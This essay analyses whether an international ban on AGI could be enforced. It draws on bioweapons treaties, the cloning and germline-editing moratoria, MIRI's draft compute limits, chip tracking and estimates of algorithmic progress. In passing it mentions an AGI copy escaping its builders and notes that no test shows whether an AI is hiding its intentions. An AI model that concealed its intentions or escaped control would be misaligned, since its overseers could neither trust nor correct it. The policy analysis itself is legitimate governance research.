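The most important difference between these bans and a ban on AGI is how much cheating they can withstand. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a massive scale for nearly two decades. The violations caused no global catastrophe, and the treaty was still in force when Yeltsin admitted them. The Soviet program had not led other governments to acquire biological weapons. North Korea's nuclear tests likewise did not lead the older nuclear powers to resume testing. These bans aim to keep biological weapons and nuclear tests rare, and they can still do that reasonably well after one or several countries have cheated.

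The world was also lucky. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the outbreak caused by the Sverdlovsk leak ended after dozens of deaths. Alibek's colleagues were also working with smallpox, which does, and an escape could have killed people in countries that had obeyed the ban.

A ban meant to stop anyone from ever building AGI can still achieve its purpose after a violation if the violation is stopped in time. For example, inspectors might find a hidden cluster halfway through a training run and shut it down. But if anyone succeeds in building AGI, the ban has failed, no matter how many governments still obey the treaty. If the AGI is as dangerous as the ban's supporters fear, people might not survive to negotiate another one.

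A ban might survive a government building an AGI, taking fright and deleting it, if the AGI were contained, but the ban would then be much harder to keep. Countries can give up a technology after building it, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990. But an AGI, unlike a bomb, could be copied over the internet, so its builders would have to be sure that no copy had escaped and that nobody had kept the design. Even then, the ban would have to stop other governments from rebuilding something they knew could be built.

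A ban on AGI fails if even one government breaks it, so small risks add up. Suppose ten governments could build AGI in secret, and each has only a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The ban then has about a 1% chance of failing each year and a 37% chance of lasting a century. On average, one of the ten would build AGI within a century and the other nine would comply throughout, which would be a great success by the standards used to judge the Biological Weapons Convention.

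Speed of detection matters much more as well. A spy service that discovers a secret weapons programme after ten years can still do some good, but one that discovers an AGI project after it succeeds has missed its chance. If p is the chance of exposing a project in any year, the chance that a project lasting n years finishes unexposed is

(1 − p)^n

Pasechnik defected 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. If secret AGI projects also took 14 years to expose on average, the chance of exposing one in any given year (p) would be about 7%, and a five-year project would have a 69% chance of finishing before it was exposed. If inspectors had a 50% chance of finding the project each year, its chance of finishing first would fall to 3%. The 7% figure rests on a single Soviet programme, which is thin evidence, and the 50% figure would require inspectors with access to the buildings,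 which neither treaty has. Governments would then have to act on what the inspectors found. The Soviet programme was still running when Pasechnik described it to the British, more than five years after Washington's first formal accusation.

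## What restraint on human cloning and germline editing shows

Arms-control treaties restrain governments, which usually have other weapons to fall back on. A moratorium on AI would also have to restrain scientists and companies who believe their work will help people. The closest precedents come from human reproduction. Scientists first cloned a sheep from an adult sheep's cell 30 years ago, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. Gene editing led to human births much sooner, after a researcher in China edited the embryos of twin girls only six years after the invention of the tool he used.

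In reproductive cloning, a scientist would remove the nucleus, which holds nearly all the DNA, from a human egg and replace it with the nucleus of a cell from the person being cloned. The scientist would then prompt the egg to divide and place the embryo in a womb. The child would be more or less an identical twin of that person, born years later. In therapeutic cloning, scientists let the embryo grow for only a few days and then take stem cells from it, which destroys it.

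Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or early embryo. The resulting child carries the change in cells throughout its body, including those that make eggs or sperm. Ordinary gene therapy changes only some of a patient's cells, and the patient's children don't inherit the change.

### Thirty years without a verified human clone

The Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Its scientists had put new nuclei into 277 eggs to get one living lamb. Many governments outlawed human cloning over the next few years. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and a Council of Europe protocol that took effect the same year binds the countries that have ratified it. In the United States, the House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate didn't, and no federal law followed. Some states have their own bans,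 and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that nobody may try to clone a person without its permission.

Negotiations on a worldwide treaty failed at the United Nations even though reproductive cloning had no real defenders there. The General Assembly had endorsed work on a treaty in 2001, but countries couldn't agree whether it should also ban therapeutic cloning. In March 2005 they settled for a declaration calling on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". The vote was 84 in favour and 34 against, with 37 abstentions. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) adds that 36 countries were absent and that the declaration is non-binding.

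China, India, Britain and France all opposed reproductive cloning, but they voted against the declaration because its text could also rule out therapeutic cloning. Britain's representative said the Assembly had missed an opportunity to adopt a treaty against reproductive cloning, and Singapore's said the original initiative had been "hijacked". An AI treaty could fail in the same way if governments that all wanted to prevent superintelligence disagreed about whether to also ban AGI or automated AI research.

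Several people have claimed to have cloned a human being, but no independent scientist has verified the birth of a cloned person. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company with links to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl it called Eve. It promised DNA tests but never produced them. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, also announced cloning attempts, but neither supplied evidence of a birth. A cloned baby could have been born in secret, because it would look like any other baby, and only comparing its DNA with that of the person it was cloned from would show that it was a clone.

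In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported that they had cloned two macaque monkeys by the same basic method that produced Dolly the sheep. Because humans are also primates, this made it harder to argue that human cloning was impossible. But the method was still very inefficient. The team placed 79 embryos cloned from a fetus's cells in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy monkeys. When the team used cells from adults, 42 surrogates gave birth to only two monkeys, and both soon died.

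### Why nobody seems to have cloned a person

Law alone can't explain why there is no verified human clone, because countries without a clear ban haven't produced one either. The danger to the child probably matters more. If human cloning went about as well as monkey cloning, a doctor would need dozens of women to provide eggs and carry pregnancies, most of which would fail, and any children born might die within days. A doctor who did this openly would find it very hard to keep a medical career. Companies already clone dogs and horses for customers who pay tens of thousands of dollars, so there is a market for cloning where people tolerate the failures.

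Hardly anyone has a strong reason to want a human clone. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory, gives many infertile couples a child of their own, and donated eggs or sperm help many of the others. No government would gain much by being the first to clone a person, since a clone would take as long to grow up as any other child. Stigma surely deters some scientists and investors, but it has never been tested against a cloning procedure that was safe and popular.

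The cloning record therefore shows 30 years of restraint towards something dangerous that few people wanted, and plenty of people want AGI.

### The edited babies

In November 2018, at an international summit in Hong Kong, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, claimed that he had edited the genomes of twin girls, Lulu and Nana (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to edit their embryos, disabling a gene that helps the virus enter cells. Doctors already had safe ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his child, so the editing exposed the children to unknown risks for very little benefit.

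Reporters had already published the story. *MIT Technology Review* found documents about the project in a Chinese register of clinical trials, and the Associated Press reported the births the next day. The scientist had also made YouTube videos announcing the births. The world therefore learned of the experiment from a public filing and a scientist who wanted credit for it, rather than from inspectors, and only after the girls had been born.

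In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The case also confirmed that a third edited baby existed. Since 2021 it has been a specific crime in China to implant edited or cloned embryos.

Many other countries already had rules against what he did. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had relevant laws, guidelines or other policy documents. Seventy-five prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions. None of the 106 explicitly permitted it. The other 31 had an unclear policy or none, and the survey left out nearly half of the world's countries. A prohibition in a guideline may also carry no penalty.

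Marcy Darnovsky co-wrote the survey and ran the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for strict limits on the technology. She thought that with so much consensus "a global agreement could be within reach", according to the centre's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. Six years later there is still no worldwide treaty, and *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (2026) calls the global rules fragmented and largely voluntary.

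### A moratorium that scientists keep extending

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit responded to the births by saying that the risks were too great to permit clinical trials "at this time". In the same statement they said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards such trials, as quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (2025). In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others went further, calling in *Nature* for a moratorium on edited births. They suggested that no country allow any for perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it gave notice and consulted the public.

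In 2020 the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society published a report that came close to setting conditions for ending the restraint on germline editing. It described how a country might approve such editing in limited circumstances if the country met various criteria, according to *Reactions to the National Academies/Royal Society Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing*.

In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on germline editing. They cited a lack of evidence that editing embryos is safe, the small number of patients who would need it and the absence of an ethical consensus (International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy [ISCT], 2025). They wanted stronger laws and also proposed denying grants and academic credit to researchers who broke the rules and restricting their access to equipment. Bruce Levine, a past president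 of ISCT, said "We simply lack the tools to make it safe now" and expected this to remain true for at least ten years (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025).

A five-year moratorium starting in 2019 would have ended in 2024, while this one would run until 2035. Barnett expects governments to extend an AI pause in much the same way. But the scientists were extending a request that they had no power to enforce. Members of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine also develop treatments for people born with genetic diseases, and some of those treatments would lose patients if parents could have an embryo corrected instead.

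### The companies

Three months after the call, Cathy Tie's start-up Manhattan Project became the first company to announce that it would try to create gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). It closed in March 2026 because of what Tie called "co-founder conflict", and she started another company, Origin Genomics, the same month. Origin Genomics said at its launch that it would work only in the United States, do only research and advance only when it met safety thresholds. Its scientists test editing tools on cells from embryos donated by families with inherited diseases. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to change the law so that the FDA can consider trials, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making* (2026).

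Preventive, a San Francisco company founded by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, has raised $30 million. This is the largest known investment in germline editing, according to a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. The company's backers include Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Oliver Mulherin, Sam Altman's husband (Fortune, 2025). Preventive says it won't begin human trials until it has established that editing is safe.

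According to *The Independent*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering running tests in the United Arab Emirates. The company says it is doing only preclinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*. Others could go abroad even if Preventive does not. The medical news site STAT found that clinics in countries with little regulation now routinely offer "three-person IVF", which the United States prohibits. The procedure uses a third person's egg to replace faulty DNA outside the nucleus. A family can travel to such a clinic much more easily than a company can move a frontier AI project.

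Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* mentions another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, and a June 2025 meeting of investors, scientists and prospective parents in Berkeley. The Berkeley Genomics Project convened the meeting. Its co-founder Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, has argued for human enhancement as a way out of an AI ban. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who had spent six years working on embryo editing, told Undark he had seen no sign of commercial interest until 2025, when several companies appeared at once.

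None of these companies has announced a pregnancy, and $30 million is tiny compared with investment in AI. But Harrington estimated in 2024 that the procedure costs a few thousand dollars per embryo, so it wouldn't need as much investment as AI does.

### What governments have done since

Japan already prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but offenders faced no penalty. In July 2026 its parliament passed a law with criminal penalties, which take effect in July 2027, according to UA.News. Researchers may still edit embryos in the laboratory under a ministry's supervision. Tsutomu Sawai, a professor at Hiroshima University, welcomed the law but wrote that new safety data or a change in ethical views could justify revisiting the prohibition.

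The Netherlands has relaxed a related rule. On 10 November 2026 its senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research (Infobae, *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos*, 2026). Scientists may keep these embryos for at most 14 days and may not place them in a womb, and reproductive cloning and inherited edits remain illegal. Opponents fear that the law will still lead to designer babies. The law could help scientists make editing safer, because they need to observe the first hours after fertilisation and embryos left over from IVF are already too old for that.

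The American ban is not permanent law. Since 2015 Congress has attached a sentence to its annual spending legislation that stops the FDA from considering an application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the sentence out, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later. The ban has lasted more than a decade, but it would lapse without a repeal if Congress failed to renew it in any one year.

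Britain has shown how a restriction based on safety can be relaxed. In 2015 Parliament kept its prohibition on germline editing but made an exception for three-person IVF, which it judged safe and valuable enough after years of scientific reviews and public consultation. The procedure replaces DNA that mothers pass to their children, so the change is inherited, though it doesn't edit DNA in the nucleus. By July 2025 doctors had reported eight births, and Australia has legalised the procedure too.

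### Whether safety explains the difference

Most governments with a policy on cloning and inherited edits object to both, often in the same law. Yet entrepreneurs are raising money to edit embryos, and no comparable group is trying to clone people. This is probably because editing has become safer and more useful, while cloning has improved less. Newer, more precise tools can change a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, and editing could help some couples whose embryos would all inherit a disease.

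Cathy Tie relies on this kind of progress when she calls embryo editing a "moral imperative". TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* reports that researchers at Columbia University used a newer tool on human embryos with notable precision in June 2026, and that Tie cited their work as evidence that safe editing is within reach. A headline listed by ISCT that month read "Base editing in human embryos fixes some mutations and creates others". Both descriptions can be accurate. A safety-based moratorium ends when enough powerful people believe the technology is safe, which may happen before it is safe.

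Demand may matter more than safety. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have doctors test their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one, so Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, says editing would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction". Screening can still leave couples with few suitable embryos. After three rounds of IVF, one Californian couple had eight chromosomally normal embryos, and only three were free of the father's disease variant. Screening also creates potential customers for editing. Nucleus Genomics already offers parents predictions of their embryos' height and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, and a company that could edit embryos for those traits would presumably find buyers. Tie says she has no interest in offering such edits.

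He Jiankui's case counts against the theory that pressure on the restraint comes from improving safety. He created gene-edited babies in 2018, when the method was much cruder and nearly all his colleagues thought it reckless. Ambition and access to an IVF clinic were enough for him to proceed. Since then, people who want edited babies have begun to raise money openly and lobby Congress. Improving safety may therefore do more to weaken the law than to cause secret violations.

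Two cases can't settle this, particularly when so much else differs between them. Gene editing benefits from a large legal industry that improves its tools in order to treat patients, whereas human cloning has no such industry. Embryo editing also needs far fewer eggs. The difference between the records might even be luck. CRISPR is 14 years old and one scientist is known to have broken the taboo, which suggests a yearly risk of roughly 7%. If cloning had carried the same risk, it would still have had an 11% chance of getting through 30 years without a violation. (A moratorium on AGI with a 7% yearly risk would be more likely than not to fail within ten years.)

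### "Not yet safe" and "wrong in itself"

Someone can oppose a technology because it isn't safe yet or because it would be wrong even if it were safe. A moratorium based on danger loses its justification once the technology is shown to be safe, even if no one wrote that condition down. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) finds that all nations agree heritable editing should not proceed for now, but predicts that they will diverge if scientists show it is safe and effective.

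Suppose 70% of voters oppose a technology, half of them only because it's dangerous. If scientists make it safe and everyone accepts this, opposition falls to 35% and the ban loses its majority. If only a fifth of the opponents had objected solely because of the danger, opposition would fall to 56% and the ban would keep its majority. A poll on whether voters support a ban can't distinguish these cases.

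The 2005 declaration on cloning opposes it on grounds of human dignity, and better laboratory technique won't remove that objection. This might help explain why cloning has so few advocates. But human cloning has never become safe, so thirty years of restraint don't show whether people would keep opposing it on principle if they could have a healthy cloned child.

Objections of principle do sometimes give way. Before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, critics condemned the procedure as unnatural and dangerous. By 2023 it accounted for 2.6% of American births, or about 96,000 babies, according to Undark. The Catholic Church still objects to IVF, but the procedure spread even in mainly Catholic countries. The old Dutch rule on research embryos, which dated from 2002, also rested largely on principle, since nobody thought that embryos in a dish would harm the public. Its supporters argued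 that it was wrong to create human life in order to destroy it, but they lost by three votes in the senate.

A ban based on principle can last after the technology becomes safe, but only if people keep believing in the principle when they could gain by dropping it.

### Which kind the AI proposals are

Most proposals for an AI moratorium resemble the ones for germline editing. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, MIRI's draft agreement and OpenAI's proposal would all relax the restrictions once the danger had passed. (The statement also requires public support, which people could withhold on principle.)

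Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence has no exit condition, but part of its definition covers systems capable of disempowering humanity, and a later Congress could decide that some new design isn't capable of that. Sobel's bill likewise defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to British security. Legislators who vote for a ban with no exit condition may still see it as a safety measure to be lifted if the danger passes, rather than as a matter of principle.

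Stop AI's claim that human thought should always keep its leading place is much closer to the dignity argument against cloning. A permanent AI moratorium would need many more supporters who think this way and would turn down the cures and wealth that a safe AGI could provide.

A safety-based AI ban could still last much longer than the restraint on embryo editing. Scientists can check an edited embryo's DNA for mistakes, although this doesn't tell them everything about the child's health. They have no comparable test of whether an AI is hiding its intentions. A mistake with an embryo harms one child and perhaps that child's descendants, so a country might accept a small risk and proceed with a few families. If AGI could kill everyone, a sensible government would demand far stronger evidence of safety, and might not get it for generations.

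Moral objections can also drive away some of a ban's supporters. Nearly every government at the United Nations opposed reproductive cloning, but when the text invoked dignity and human life, 34 countries voted against it and 37 abstained. People who think AGI is dangerous and people who think it would be wrong in itself can campaign together for a ban today. But if the ban were written to stay in force even after AGI became safe, supporters who hope to use a safe AGI one day would have good reason to vote against it.

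## Whether falling computing costs and better algorithms would defeat enforcement

Most proposals for a ban would have inspectors look for large clusters of chips. How long that could work depends on how fast algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, and on whether the ban itself would slow both trends.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before starting a supervised run, a developer would have to show inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Anyone could train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission.

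The draft would set a lower cap, 10^23 FLOP, on any further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of them can be downloaded freely, so governments could no longer withdraw those from use. The draft also allows exemptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit of 16 H100 chips and move it into a declared building. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. They would need permission to move chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

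The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used fairly efficiently, would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with an unregistered cluster could train a forbidden model, but only slowly. A lower limit on chips would be safer but harder to enforce. Intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s from its size and power consumption. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 could be quite difficult to find.

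Inspectors can track new chips because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process that most AI chips use. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. Under the draft, inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Tracking will get harder if China's own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips, continues to grow.

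Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI points out that smuggled chips may leave no sales records for investigators to follow. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who argued that only a police state could sustain a long pause.) Most of the world's AI computing power is in a few large data centres, but the danger depends on how many chips are missing, not on their share of the total.

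Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips were doing, because the draft lets companies keep running existing models. With current methods, training a model moves much more data between chips than running it does. Slow cables between the chips would therefore let a data centre serve customers but prevent it from training a large model. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power consumption and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

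### How fast chips and algorithms improve

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a figure from the research group Epoch AI that computing power per dollar has been growing by about 30% a year. At that rate, the price of computing power equal to 16 H100s would fall from $500,000 in 2025 to about $36,000 after ten years and $2,600 after twenty. The draft measures clusters by computing power rather than price, so cheaper chips wouldn't raise the legal limit. But many more people could afford an illegal cluster, and more efficient chips would also use less electricity and be easier to hide. The draft therefore forbids research into better AI chips and better ways of making them.

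Algorithms have improved much faster. The threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found an improvement of about 22,000-fold over the period. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions an objection to this estimate by the economist Parker Whitfill. Models that used more computation also tended to look more efficient, so the analysis may have credited better algorithms with some of the gains from extra computation. Correcting for this might reduce the total about tenfold, which would still leave roughly a twofold improvement each year.

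*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, gives a much higher estimate. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model had. The computation required fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 in an average that weighted the levels by the author's own judgement. For the following year, the author expected a factor of about 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

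The 16-fold and 60-fold figures measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. A developer who wants to match last year's best model can often train a smaller model on its answers, and can also prepare the smaller model for well-known tests. Under a successful ban, nobody would have an AGI to learn from. The figures are therefore a better guide to how fast AGI would spread once somebody built it than to how soon somebody could secretly build the first one.

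*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two estimates in between, of 3.5-fold and tenfold improvement a year. Both cover all stages of training.

### How long the gap would last

Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. Nobody knows the real figure, but this one is a thousand times the draft's limit. Suppose also that someone secretly uses the largest cluster that the draft leaves unregistered. Sixteen H100s, running at half their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, supply about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year. (At the lower precision that Scher and colleagues assume, they would supply twice as much.) A year's work on this cluster therefore falls short by a factor of 4,000. If better methods divide the computation needed by f each year, the time until the cluster is large enough is

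t = ln(gap) ÷ ln(f)

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Where the figure comes from | Years to close a 4,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | Catching up, weighted average | 2 |
| 16-fold | Catching up, median | 3 |
| 3-fold | Historical estimate, 2012–2023 | 7.5 |
| 1.2-fold | Assumed, for a ban that slows research | 45 |
| 1.02-fold | Assumed, for a ban that almost stops it | More than 400 |

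The starting assumptions matter less than the speed of progress. If a dangerous model needed a hundred times more computation (10^29 FLOP), the wait at the threefold rate would be only about four years longer. Halving the permitted cluster to eight H100s would add less than eight months at the threefold rate, but 35 years at the 1.02-fold rate. Every other restriction would therefore delay a dangerous model much longer if the ban also slowed research.

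Approved training would become dangerous before secret training did. A lawful run of 10^24 FLOP is a factor of 1,000 below the assumed danger level of 10^27, and at the threefold annual rate that gap closes in a little over six years. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the legal limit. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower it immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

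The table shows the earliest date at which a hidden cluster could produce a dangerous model. The ban might last well beyond that date if everyone who owned enough chips chose to obey it. But it would then depend on the restraint of a very large number of people, and its yearly risk of failure would presumably be much higher.

If f stays above 1 by any fixed amount, the gap eventually closes. A permanent ban requires progress to slow so quickly that all future improvements combined stay below a factor of 4,000. If the pace of progress halves every T years, total future progress equals T ÷ ln 2 years of progress at the starting pace. The pace would therefore have to halve at least every 5.2 years if it started at threefold a year, and at least every 2.1 years if it started at 16-fold.

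### Whether AGI has a minimum price

The gap would also stay open if training an AGI always required more computation than a hidden cluster could supply. Some minimum must exist, because learning takes computation, but nobody has shown that it is high. Scher and colleagues note that today's AI needs far more data than a person does, which suggests that researchers can still find much more efficient methods.

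The unregistered cluster could perform 10^24 FLOP in four years, which is Matthew Barnett's brain-based estimate of the computation needed for human-level AI. Human-level AI might need less than that, since there is no particular reason to think that brains learn as efficiently as possible.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which there would be a minimum. Researchers usually assume that a model's capability C is its algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by its training computation T:

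C = A × T

A good enough algorithm can then make up for any shortage of chips, since the computation needed for a given capability is C ÷ A, which keeps shrinking as A grows. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computation to take advantage of them:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this example, if a ban holds computation T fixed, capability can't rise above T², however good the algorithms become. Reaching a given capability C therefore always takes at least √C of computation. Cunningham and colleagues use the example to illustrate how algorithms might depend on scale, and don't claim that it describes real AI. Even if it did, a hidden cluster might still be able to supply that minimum.

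Setting a high minimum size for banned clusters wouldn't make the ban permanent if chips kept getting cheaper. A cluster 4,000 times as powerful as 16 H100s would have cost about $2 billion in 2025. If computing power per dollar grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same computing power would cost about $500,000 after 32 years. Inspectors would then have to find illegal clusters that a small company could afford and perhaps house in an ordinary building. To enforce the ban, they would also need either a halt to chip improvements or records that tracked almost every chip in the world.

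### Whether progress would continue under a ban

All these estimates of progress come from years in which developers kept buying more chips. Nobody has observed AI research under a ban, so the evidence about how a ban would affect it is indirect.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold improvement. They took a small language model with a modern design, replaced one improvement at a time with an older method, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements they tested made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements together, including the change from the LSTM (the standard design before the transformer), made a 7.9-fold difference, although multiplying the separate effects would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested,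 they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If the trend held up to the amount of computation that notable models used in 2023, an early transformer would have a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data, which also helps mainly at large scale, contributed another factor of 3.7. Counted in doublings, these two changes made up 88% of the progress the researchers could account for.

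If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries came from applying two discoveries with ever larger computing budgets. A ban that froze those budgets would stop that part of the progress. They also point out that a method that works well only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without large clusters might never recognise it. They conclude that limits on computation, including legal ones, "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress.

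The 352-fold figure requires a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers and frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the difference between the two. The study covers methods up to 2023 and leaves out the training that produces today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

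The study's small models are also far smaller than anything a serious violator would train. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for 2023 assumes a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could perform almost 20 times that many operations in a year, so its owner would already get the full benefit of the transformer. MIRI's limits would prevent only the gains that appear at still larger scales.

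Peter Barnett's 2025 study suggests that researchers would still make many discoveries under limits on computation. He listed 36 improvements to the first, main stage of training that the developers of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used. For each one, he estimated how much computation the original researchers had spent on experiments and how powerful their hardware was. About half of the improvements could have been developed under a hardware limit of eight H100s, and about half under a separate limit on total computation equal to what OpenAI used to train its 2019 model, GPT-2. Nine of the 36 had needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same calculation.

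Barnett concludes that limits on computation alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He counted only published experiments, so he missed the failed ones and often the later work that showed an improvement still helped in larger models. His count therefore understates how much computation the research took. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would have found ways to use less. The computation behind a typical improvement has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median improvement that needed substantial computation would take 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows for a single training run. A ban might therefore hold back future discoveries more than it would have held back past ones.

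The transformer shows how both studies could be right. The experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, and 16 H100s could now repeat them in about an hour and a half. Yet Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress they explain to the transformer, because its advantage grew as developers trained larger models. A ban with MIRI's limits wouldn't have stopped anyone from inventing the transformer, though tighter limits might have kept them from finding out how valuable it was.

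Cunningham and colleagues raise a more basic objection to assuming that progress will always depend on scale. They accept that most recent progress has favoured large models, but suggest that this may be because developers were scaling up. A company that expects to have ten times more chips next year looks for methods that will work at that scale. Under a ban, researchers who still wanted progress would have a strong reason to search for methods that work on a few chips, and they might find some that nobody has looked for before.

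There is already some evidence of algorithmic progress in fairly small models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but it was about 50 times the size of the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained.

The number of people working on the problem may matter as much as the number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the speed of improvement depends on research effort R and on the efficiency A that researchers have already achieved:

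dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

When β is above zero, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Very roughly, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which in this model makes λ equal to β. If a ban then froze research effort at its present level, efficiency after t years would be higher by a factor of

(1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where g is the present growth rate, ln 3 or about 1.1. If β is 0.2, the 4,000-fold gap closes after about 19 years instead of 7.5. If β is 0.5, it takes about 113 years, or more than 350 if the ban also removes nine-tenths of the effort. Nobody knows the right value of β for AI research under a ban, and the answer depends heavily on it. But the calculation shows that a ban wouldn't have to stop every researcher to gain decades or even centuries. It also shows that a constant effort, however small, closes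 the gap in the end.

### Policing research

MIRI's draft restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. A technical body would decide which work to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing forbidden research. Specific applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling would remain legal.

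The draft's enforcers could begin by monitoring a fairly small group. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview these people, track who employed them, and place auditors in former AI laboratories. Governments could also pay the staff to do other work. In 1994 an international centre began funding peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad.

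Inspecting approved training runs could reveal some violations. In the monitored range between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would be allowed to use only methods on an official list. If an unfamiliar method appeared in their code, inspectors would have evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Inspectors could also test the finished models, and the limits could be lowered if models of the same size were getting more capable.

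These methods work best while building AGI still requires rare skills and large numbers of chips. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues think that tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If a discovery made AGI simple enough to build with a modest cluster, interviewing a few thousand experts wouldn't be enough. People might also try to spread a training run across many small sites, and the draft restricts research on that too.

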